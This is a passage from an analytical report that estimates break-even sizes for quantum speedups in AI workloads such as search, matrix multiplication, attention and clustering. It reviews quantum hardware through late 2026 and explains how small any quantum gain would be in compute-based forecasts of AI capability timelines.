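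That advantage is small. For a matrix 16,000 wide, N^(1/4) is about 11, so the quantum computer reduces the number of steps by a factor of at most about 11, but each step costs 10¹³ times as much. The break-even size is C⁴, or N = 10⁵². A matrix that wide would have 10¹⁰⁴ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Nobody uses classical algorithms with exponents near 9/4. Pass (2026) gives an explicit one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* but calls it "galactic" because its running time has an enormous constant factor. An algorithm that takes K·N^2.25 steps beats the usual N³ method only when N^0.75 is larger than K. If K were a billion, N would have to exceed a trillion. Programmers sometimes use Strassen's method for large matrices, but rarely anything with a lower exponent. A quantum computer today would therefore have to beat N³, with a break-even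 size of 10¹³, or Strassen's N^2.81, with a break-even size of about 10¹⁶.

The theorem also applies only to exact products, while the quantum method gives estimates. A classical computer can estimate each inner product too, with about 1/ε² of Tang's random draws. The fairer comparison is therefore N²/ε quantum steps against N²/ε² classical ones, so the quantum computer needs fewer steps by a factor of 1/ε, whatever the size of the matrix. With an error of 1%, that factor is 100. To break even, the error would have to be as small as 10⁻¹³, which is far more precision than neural networks need.

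### Attention and other parts of a neural network

In a language model, the attention mechanism compares every token with every other token. For N tokens, each represented by d numbers, this takes about N²·d steps. A quantum algorithm from 2023 needs about N^1.5·√k·d steps if each token has at most k others that matter to it. If one quantum step takes as long as C classical steps, the quantum algorithm breaks even at C²·k tokens. With C = 10¹³ and k = 100, that is 10²⁸ tokens in a single input, while the whole training set of a current language model has about 10¹³.

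In 2019, Jonathan Allcock and colleagues proposed another quantum method, which speeds up the inner products inside a neural network. With this method, the number of steps needed to run a trained model grows with the number of neurons instead of the number of connections between them. A neuron in Llama 3 405B has about 16,000 connections, so the method reduces the number of steps by a factor of at most about 16,000, before counting the extra steps that precision requires.

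### Exponential speedups

If a quantum algorithm takes log₂ n steps and a classical one takes n, and each quantum step counts as 10¹³ classical steps, they break even when 10¹³·log₂ n = n, or at n of about 5 × 10¹⁴. At that size, the quantum algorithm takes about 49 steps instead of 500 trillion.

Gundlach and colleagues apply this comparison to clustering, which AI developers use to remove duplicates from training data and choose useful examples. The researchers expect language-model data sets, now at about 10¹³ tokens, to more than double each year for at least the next few years. If the data sets doubled each year, they would reach the break-even size in about six years.

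Here, the conditions for the speedup matter more than the cost of the hardware. The data must fall into clear clusters and must already be in a QRAM, and C doesn't include the cost of building one. The comparison also assumes that no fast classical algorithm exists, but Tang found one for supervised clustering, which leaves the quantum computer only a quadratic advantage in the precision. With typical distances of about 1, it would then break even only at an error of about 10⁻¹³.

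For some other low-rank problems, Chakrabarti and colleagues proved a wider gap, with ρ quantum lookups against ρ⁴ classical ones. If lookups determine the cost, the break-even value of ρ is the cube root of 10¹³, or about 22,000. That corresponds to an effective rank, ρ², of about 460 million, which a matrix 16,000 wide can't reach because its rank is at most 16,000.

### The one-month limit

Even past the break-even size, a quantum calculation may take too long to be useful, so Gundlach and colleagues require that it take no more than a month.

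At 20,000 steps a second, a quantum computer can take about 5 × 10¹⁰ steps in a month, enough for Grover's algorithm to search about 3 × 10²¹ items. This would cost around $4 million. The same money would rent 1,900 H100s for the month, which could perform about 10²⁵ operations. If checking an item takes one operation, the H100s could search nearly 4,000 times as many items as the quantum computer.

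Adding quantum computers speeds up a search less than adding AI chips does. If 100 quantum computers each search a hundredth of the list, they finish only ten times sooner than one would, because a quantum search's time grows with the square root of the list's length. A hundred times as many AI chips would finish 100 times sooner.

Faster gates help more, because they reduce both the number of steps needed to break even and the time each step takes. A quantum computer that ran 14 times as fast for the same price would cut the 16-year search to about a month and the break-even size to 5 × 10²³ items, close to the 10²⁴ that Gundlach and colleagues give for hyperparameter search. For matrix multiplication against N³, the quantum computer would have to run about 120,000 times as fast for the same price. Extra qubits make little difference, since an index into a list of 10²⁶ items takes only 87.

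Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated trends in gate speed, error rates, qubit numbers and AI chips to estimate when each class of algorithm would first be worth running on a quantum computer. For dense matrix multiplication, nearly every version of their forecast gave a date after 2050, because no input large enough to benefit would finish in time. Attention fails for the same reason. Search could be worthwhile earlier, but only for implausibly large experiments, and the date would be later if quantum algorithms have large constant factors. Algorithms with exponential speedups would be worthwhile first and depend least on hardware trends, provided their other conditions hold. The researchers conclude that quantum computers won't meaningfully affect deep learning in the next decade or two without a breakthrough.

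### How reliable is the estimate?

The figure of 10¹³ is rough and could be too high or too low. IBM's price is for a small, scarce machine, and prices could fall a long way if companies built quantum computers in large numbers. A thousandfold fall would reduce C to 10¹⁰. But Choi and colleagues assumed that each logical qubit needs 1,000 physical qubits, and IBM's machine has only 27. The factor of 100 for error correction covers the extra time but not the extra qubits, so a machine that could run these algorithms would be much larger and probably more expensive.

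The comparison also treats a quantum gate as equal to a floating-point operation, although a gate does much less. Long multiplication of two 8-bit numbers takes 64 AND operations, one for each pairing of a bit from the first number with a bit from the second, and a quantum computer needs a three-qubit Toffoli gate for each. A Toffoli gate takes 10 to 100 times as long as a two-qubit gate. Choi and colleagues reply that the difference cancels out if each algorithm's running time is counted in its own machine's operations. But this works only if the constant factors are known, and both papers set them to one.

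Gundlach and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that programmers can't optimise quantum algorithms properly until they have machines to run them on. In quantum chemistry, better algorithms have already cut the constants by many orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also varied the constants by factors from a thousandth to 10,000, and the date for dense matrix multiplication still almost always fell after 2050.

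The table shows the break-even sizes for three values of C. The lowest, 10⁶, applies to problems that a classical computer can't split into parallel parts, and such problems are rare in AI.

| Problem | Quantum and classical steps | Size in AI today | C = 10¹³ | C = 10¹⁰ | C = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | √n and n | Hundreds of experiments | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ | 10¹² |
| Matrix multiplication, usual method | N² and N³ | About 16,000 wide | 10¹³ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
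| Matrix multiplication, best exponent | N² and N^2.25 | About 16,000 wide | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁴ |
| Low-rank linear algebra (effective rank) | ρ and ρ⁴ | At most 16,000 | 5 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁶ | 10⁴ |
| Exponential speedup | log n and n | 10¹³ tokens | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10⁷ |

Even with C = 10⁶, search and matrix multiplication problems would have to be impractically large before a quantum computer was faster. Low-rank linear algebra would be borderline, and an exponential speedup would make a quantum computer faster on data sets much smaller than today's. An error of several orders of magnitude in C therefore wouldn't change the conclusion for the operations that take up most of AI's computing time.

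### Why quadratic speedups are not enough

In 2021 Ryan Babbush and colleagues at Google reached a similar conclusion, starting from engineering estimates of how long error-corrected gates take rather than from rental prices. They argued that researchers should look for speedups larger than quadratic.

This follows from the break-even formula. If a quantum computer needs M steps and a classical one needs Mᵈ, they break even when M = C^(1/(d−1)). The table shows how long a quantum computer takes to run that many steps at 20,000 a second.

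| Speedup | Time to break even, C = 10¹³ | Time to break even, C = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (d = 2) | 16 years | 6 days |
| Cubic (d = 3) | 2.6 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Quartic (d = 4) | 1 second | 0.1 seconds |

These times assume that each step is a single operation, but a search step might require running a whole program to check one candidate. If that took a million operations on either machine, every break-even time would be a million times longer. With C = 10¹³, a quartic speedup would then break even after about 12 days and a quadratic one after 16 million years.

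Quantum computers don't offer even a quadratic speedup for matrix multiplication. If a quantum computer takes M steps, the usual classical method takes M^1.5, and a classical method with the best possible exponent would take M^1.125.

### Quantum hardware in late 2026

In December 2025, John Preskill reviewed the state of quantum hardware in a talk that Quantum Frontiers published as *Quantum computing in the second quantum century* (2025). IBM and Google had superconducting processors with more than 100 qubits and an error rate approaching one in 1,000 per two-qubit gate. Quantinuum's trapped-ion machine was more accurate but orders of magnitude slower. Neutral-atom machines had thousands of qubits but made more errors. Computations then used thousands of two-qubit gates, while a wide range of useful applications would need billions or trillions.

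Quantum hardware has progressed more slowly than some forecasts predicted, and its makers have to choose between adding qubits and improving their quality. In 2023 Choi and colleagues extrapolated IBM's plans to 40,000 physical qubits by 2026 or 2027, which would have been enough to search a list of a trillion items. In May 2026 Multiverse Computing's experiment with Llama ran on an IBM processor with 156 qubits.

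The error rate determines how many physical qubits make up a logical one. For a logical qubit that may fail only once in 10¹⁸ operations, a formula that Gundlach and colleagues use gives about 4,000 physical qubits at one error in 1,000 gates, and about 900 at one error in 10,000 gates.

Error correction also limits the logical clock speed, because the machine must repeatedly check its qubits for errors. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a Toffoli gate takes about 180 rounds of checks. Some superconducting processors complete a round in about a microsecond, so they could run roughly 6,000 Toffoli gates a second, fewer than the 20,000 operations assumed above. Neutral-atom machines take about a millisecond per round, so the same method would allow about six gates a second. But the atoms can be moved next to one another, which reduces the number of rounds needed.

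Better algorithms are also reducing the requirements. Preskill reports that Craig Gidney cut the estimated number of physical qubits needed to break a widely used encryption scheme from 20 million to under a million. The attack uses Shor's algorithm, whose speedup over known classical methods is much larger than quadratic.

On 30 July 2026, IBM and its partners announced three experiments that they say demonstrate quantum advantage. According to IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, the experiment with the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits. The circuit consisted mostly of Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently, plus some T gates that make the simulation hard. The team used extra qubits to detect errors and discarded runs that failed the checks, which reduced the effective error per gate about tenfold.

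The output was random strings from a distribution believed to be hard for classical computers to sample. The main advance was a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the computation, whereas earlier sampling experiments could estimate accuracy only indirectly. Discarding faulty runs is easier than correcting them, but it becomes impractical for very long computations because almost every run has an error.

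In the second experiment, Qedma, RIKEN and BlueQubit observed quantum effects that leading classical simulations couldn't reproduce. In the third, Algorithmiq tested a way to trust a result by validating the process that produced it. Live Science's *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) refers to "useful computations", but IBM's summary of the three experiments doesn't mention machine learning. IBM keeps a public tracker where others can challenge such claims with better classical methods.

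In June 2025 IBM published plans for a 2029 machine with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million gates, and a 2033 machine with 2,000 logical qubits that can run a billion. At today's cost ratio, a quantum search needs 10¹³ steps to break even. Each step takes at least one gate, so the search needs at least 10,000 times as many gates as the 2033 machine is designed to run.

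## How should quantum computing enter a forecast of AI capabilities?

A forecast should treat quantum computing as a possible small addition to computing power, and can leave it out until at least 2035. Even if a quantum computer instantly did a tenth of the work of training an AI, AI would reach any given capability only a few weeks sooner at the current pace. Indirect effects, such as better materials for ordinary chips, could matter more.

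### How compute-based forecasts work

Many AI forecasts extrapolate effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the computation, it doubles the effective compute of every training run that uses it.

The best-known early example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report of 2020. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a person, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then estimated how fast effective compute was growing and calculated that it would reach that level in the 2050s.

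*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by the length of the tasks that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. It models this length as a function of training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor. A quantum speedup could raise either number, and the forecast depends only on their product.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs grow 3.5 times a year, and each year a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much computing as it did the year before. Multiplying these two rates gives growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the measured rate.

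Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Other estimates vary just as widely:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 times a year in a public contest to train a small language model quickly, with the data and model size fixed.
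- Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found a halving every eight months, or about 2.8 times a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly the cost of matching an existing capability falls.

With Ho's guess, effective compute grows about 50-fold a year.

Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured figure was about 3. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 4,000. Astral Codex Ten reports that correcting the inputs of a later version of the model moved its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

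### Converting a speedup into time

If a share f of the work runs s times faster, the whole job runs

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Suppose a quantum computer can speed up a tenth of AI training, so f = 0.1. Doing that part twice as fast makes the whole job 1.05 times faster, and doing it ten times as fast makes the whole job 1.10 times faster. Even an infinite speedup gives only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, because the other nine tenths take as long as before.

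The time this gain saves, in years, is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the annual growth factor. If compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 1.11 saves ln 1.11/ln 5 = 0.065 years, or 3.4 weeks. But algorithms are improving too, so the saving is smaller. If effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress, grows 50-fold a year, the same gain saves 1.4 weeks.

| Share of the work sped up | Largest possible gain | Time saved, counting only growth in compute | Time saved, counting algorithmic progress too |
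|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 2 days | 1 day |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.4 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| 50% | 2 | 5 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 10 | 17 months | 7 months |

The gain happens once, so it brings every later date in the forecast forward by the same amount. An increase in the growth rate would move distant dates forward more than near ones.

The gain would equal more weeks of progress if the trend slowed, which could happen once training runs stop getting longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* reports that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Leading models are on course to reach that limit around 2027. In an extreme case where algorithms and spending stayed flat and only chips improved, by a factor of 1.49 a year, a gain of 1.11 would equal 14 weeks of progress.

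For current AI, f = 0.1 is probably too high. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, where the break-even sizes are far too large to be practical. Supporting tasks, such as clustering the training data, are better candidates for a quantum speedup.

The quantum computer also has to cost less than the work it replaces. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Replacing a tenth of that would save at most $4 billion a year, and if the quantum computer cost more, the company would do better to buy more AI chips.

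The formula assumes that developers keep doing the same calculations, but a large speedup could make other calculations practical. Gundlach and colleagues discuss Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope to choose each training step. The method requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 500 billion weights would need a matrix with 2.5 × 10²³ entries. A quantum computer might invert it much faster. But at every step, loading and reading the data would still take time proportional to the number of weights, and nobody has shown that the method would beat gradient descent.

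Better data selection could also save more computation than the selection itself uses. Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment that used clustering to choose the most useful images from a standard data set. The model's error then fell much faster than usual as the amount of data grew. But the experiment used ordinary computers, so a quantum computer would help only with clustering that now takes too much computation.

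### More compute or a new kind of algorithm?

Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, argue for treating quantum computing as a "black box accelerator". They think it has helped people solve well-defined problems faster but has not led to new ways of defining problems, so they expect it to act like extra computing power and not to bring new insight into AI.

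This is a good default for a forecaster because a quantum speedup can then go through the formula above like any other speedup. Sevilla and Moreno call their argument exploratory and allow for exceptions. They note that extra speed could make some inefficient algorithms practical, and worry that these might be less transparent or less safe. Quantum research has also occasionally inspired new algorithms for ordinary computers, such as Tang's recommendation algorithm, which came from studying a quantum one. That kind of progress belongs in the algorithmic factor.

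In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues forecast that quantum computing would have no meaningful effect on deep learning for a "decade or two", which means until some time between 2035 and 2045. They say their conclusion on matrix multiplication could change if someone developed both a working QRAM and much faster hardware, such as quantum computers that use light.

### The case from Google

Spiropulu and Neven (2026) are more optimistic. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, they predict that AI will have "morphed into Quantum AI" by the time it is a hundred years old, in the 2050s. Hartmut Neven leads Google's quantum laboratory, and Maria Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company, so both have a commercial interest in the prediction.

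Spiropulu and Neven argue mainly by analogy with deep learning. Researchers invented the basic ideas of neural networks decades before computers were fast enough to make them useful, and found out by trial and error which designs worked. Spiropulu and Neven expect quantum machine learning to develop the same way. They write "We don't know yet" about whether its theoretical advantages matter in practice, and say that proper tests will have to wait for larger machines.

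The analogy is a fair reason not to rule out quantum learning. But small neural networks could be trained, while many quantum circuits become exponentially harder to train as they grow. Classical hardware and algorithms will also keep improving while quantum researchers wait for larger machines.

Training a network with n weights on n examples for t rounds takes about t·n² steps. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that a quantum computer with a QRAM would need about n + t·log n. For a trillion weights, a trillion examples and one round, that is about a trillion steps instead of 10²⁴. They acknowledge that a large QRAM is still "aspirational". The estimate also relies on Zlokapa and colleagues' method for very wide networks, which produces no trained weights and may offer no exponential speedup. Spiropulu and Neven's table of algorithms still lists an exponential speedup for principal component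 analysis, with the overhead of loading and reading data as the only caveat.

Another suggestion, which doesn't need a QRAM, is to use quantum communication between the distant data centres that sometimes train a large model together. For some problems, quantum states can carry the necessary information in exponentially fewer qubits than bits. If communication took a tenth of the training time, removing all of it would again make training 1.11 times as fast.

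Finally, they argue that the most advanced AI will use the most powerful computation that physics allows. This may be true, but it doesn't establish when that will happen or how much AI would gain. They define Quantum AI as AI with access to quantum computing, so a language model that sends chemistry problems to a quantum computer would count. Their prediction could therefore come true without any change in how fast developers train models.

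Other statements from Google are similar but give forecasters little to use. In The Star's *Google says commercial quantum computing applications arriving within five years* (2025), Neven expects that by about 2030 there will be real-world applications that only quantum computers can run. In The Quantum Insider's *Google Executive Says Quantum Applications Could Arrive in Five Years* (2025), Google's Julian Kelly expects the first applications to be in physics simulation and is cautious about using quantum computers to generate training data for AI. The description of a May 2026 talk, Google's *Building the quantum-AI future with Hartmut Neven and Jeff Dean*, says that quantum computing "unlocks new ways for AI models to train" but gives no figures.

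### Do published timelines include quantum computing?

Two leading compute-based forecasts leave out quantum computing. Astral Codex Ten lists the inputs to Cotra's model as spending, the price of computation, algorithmic progress and the amount of computation needed. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures group, doesn't mention quantum computing either. Its model estimates when AI will be so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI tools. The group bases this estimate on how much AI speeds up programmers, how fast AI companies' revenue grows, and how long a task AI can complete.

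Leaving out quantum computing is reasonable because of the timing. One of the three forecasters gives a 60% chance of reaching this milestone by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. IBM plans its first machine with 200 logical qubits for 2029. If AI develops this fast, the milestone will probably come before quantum computers could affect training.

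Quantum computing matters mainly to forecasts in which AI progress is slow. One criticism of Cotra's report was that an unexpected new paradigm could make its calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds that no such shift has happened so far. Quantum computing is unlikely to cause one before 2035.

### How should dequantisation change the prior?

A forecaster who hears about a new exponential speedup can start by looking at what happened to earlier ones. The table groups 14 proposals for learning from classical data by whether there was strong evidence that the problem is hard for classical computers.

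| Evidence of classical hardness | Lost the exponential gap | Undecided | No classical match known |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Nine of the proposed quantum methods have lost their claim to an exponential speedup. Classical algorithms match eight of them, from recommendations to optimised random features, and the ninth, topological data analysis, has only a polynomial speedup for nearly all data. It is undecided whether training very wide networks keeps an exponential speedup, and no classical match is known for training sparse networks. There is evidence that three tasks are hard for classical computers: sparse linear equations, quantum Boltzmann machines and the discrete-logarithm classifier.

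Among the ten decided cases without evidence of hardness, one kept its gap. With so few cases, a simple estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. This gives a new proposal of that kind a (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 17%, chance of keeping its gap.

But the cases aren't independent. Seven of the nine losses came from the same discovery about sampling low-rank data. Counting those seven as one leaves three losses and one survivor, which raises the estimate to a third.

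The list may also be unrepresentative. Spiropulu and Neven count at least 70 quantum algorithms with some advantage in how their running time grows, and many have nothing to do with learning. Researchers are more likely to publish a classical algorithm that matches a quantum one than a failed search for one, so the surviving speedups may have withstood more attempts to match them than the literature shows. For example, when reacting to a recent proof, Aaronson was surprised that OpenAI's large release of proofs in October 2026 did not include the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and assumed the company had tried to prove it.

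The age of a proposed speedup also matters. The recommendation algorithm lost its exponential advantage after two years, principal component analysis after four and optimised random features after six. The proposal for training sparse networks dates from 2023, so its survival so far is weak evidence that its speedup will last.

A proposed speedup is much more likely to survive if there is evidence that the problem is hard for classical computers, but that evidence usually comes from specially constructed data. None of the three surviving proposals with such evidence speeds up the training of a large language model. The chance that a new speedup both keeps its gap over classical algorithms and applies to a substantial share of AI training is therefore much lower than 17% to 33%, probably a few per cent.

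### Better data, materials and chips

Quantum simulations could also help AI indirectly by supplying training data for ordinary models. Besides chemistry, Spiropulu and Neven give the example of how fast particles slow down inside fusion reactor fuel. They estimate that one second of experimental data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars, and say a quantum computer could simulate the process instead.

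Such data would improve AI models of matter but would do little for a language model's ability to write code or do research, which is what most AI timelines are meant to predict. A forecaster should therefore include the data's effect in a separate forecast for chemistry and materials science.

Better chips would help AI more broadly than a direct quantum speedup, because they can speed up nearly all the work, and the gain compounds if chips keep improving faster. Sevilla and Moreno ask whether quantum simulations of materials might lead to better ordinary computers, and leave the question open. Suppose new materials raised the annual improvement in computing per dollar from 1.49 to 1.6 times. After five years, developers would have about 1.43 times as much compute as they would have had otherwise. If compute grows fivefold a year, that equals about 12 weeks of growth, more than three times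 the gain from a quantum computer instantly doing a tenth of the work.

A useful material found in simulation usually takes many years to reach a factory. Researchers also use ordinary computers and AI to search for better materials, so only the extra improvement from quantum simulation counts in a forecast. The AI Futures model doesn't include the automation of hardware research, and two of its developers adjust their forecasts by hand to account for it.

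### What happens when AI does the quantum research?

AI is already making quantum algorithms cheaper to run. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, describe how Google DeepMind used teams of AI agents to redesign quantum circuits. These circuits are too large to test on any existing machine, so the agents proved each improvement correct in the proof assistant Lean. 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main results:

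| Calculation | Reduction in cost | Logical qubits before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion fuel | 11.8 times | 5,650 → 4,338 |
| A light-sensitive molecule | 8 times | – |
| An enzyme that breaks down drugs | 2.5 times | 481 → 333 |
| One version of Grover's search | 2.57 times | – |
| Arcsine routine, used to load data | 290 times | – |

These savings make chemistry calculations more feasible. The enzyme calculation now needs fewer qubits than IBM plans for 2033, though the fusion calculation still needs more than twice as many. The savings make little difference to AI training. Reducing the resources needed for each search step by a factor of 2.57 lowers the break-even size from 10²⁶ items to 1.5 × 10²⁵. Even a 290-fold reduction per step would leave it at about 10²¹.

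AI also helps with quantum hardware. Spiropulu and Neven describe AlphaQubit, a Google neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. It made fewer mistakes than the best methods designed by people. Spiropulu and Neven also expect AI to help design and calibrate quantum chips.

AI could also find new quantum speedups or new classical algorithms that match quantum ones, and it isn't clear which it will find more of. Existing proposals without evidence that the problem is hard for classical computers are more likely to lose their advantage, because a single fast classical algorithm is enough to remove it. New quantum algorithms would offset such losses. AI is also making classical training more efficient, which raises the performance a quantum computer has to beat.

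AI should at least settle these questions sooner, because it might need only days to search for a matching classical algorithm that would take people years to find. A speedup that survived a serious AI search would deserve more trust than one that had merely gone unmatched for a few years.

Using AI in quantum computing research should bring forward the date when quantum computers become useful for chemistry, and slightly raise the chance that they eventually help train AI. It should hardly affect forecasts of when AI will reach human-level ability, because an AI that could redesign quantum computing well enough to change those forecasts would probably already have many of the capabilities they cover.

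### A conditional forecast

By default, a forecast should assume that quantum computers add nothing to effective compute before 2035. For 2035 to 2045, it's reasonable to allow about a 5% chance that they raise it by a factor of 1.1 or more. This is a rough judgement based on several new proposals, better hardware and the poor record of earlier speedups. If a factor of 1.1 saves 3.4 weeks, a 5% chance of it saves about one day on average, which is far less than the uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

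The table shows how particular developments should change this default. The probabilities are also judgements. The times account only for growth in compute, so they would be shorter if algorithms also kept improving.

| Development | Change to the forecast | Most time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Someone announces an exponential speedup without evidence of classical hardness | None until others have searched for a classical match | None yet |
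| The cost of a quantum operation falls a thousandfold | None, because search and matrix multiplication still don't break even at realistic sizes | None |
| A large QRAM works reliably without outside control at every lookup | Raise the 5% chance to about 15% | 3.4 weeks |
| A speedup with strong evidence of hardness applies to a tenth of AI training | Raise the 5% chance to about 20%, or above 50% if the hardware it needs also exists | 3.4 weeks |
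| Quantum computers speed up nearly all the matrix calculations in AI at current sizes | Recalculate with f = 0.9 | 17 months |
| Quantum simulation raises the yearly improvement in chips from 1.49 to 1.6 times | Raise the growth of training compute from 5 to about 5.4 times a year | 12 weeks after five years |
| Quantum computers produce large amounts of accurate chemistry data | Raise forecasts for AI in chemistry and materials science only | None for general AI |
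| Someone finds a classical match for training sparse networks | None, because the default gives that speedup almost no weight | None |
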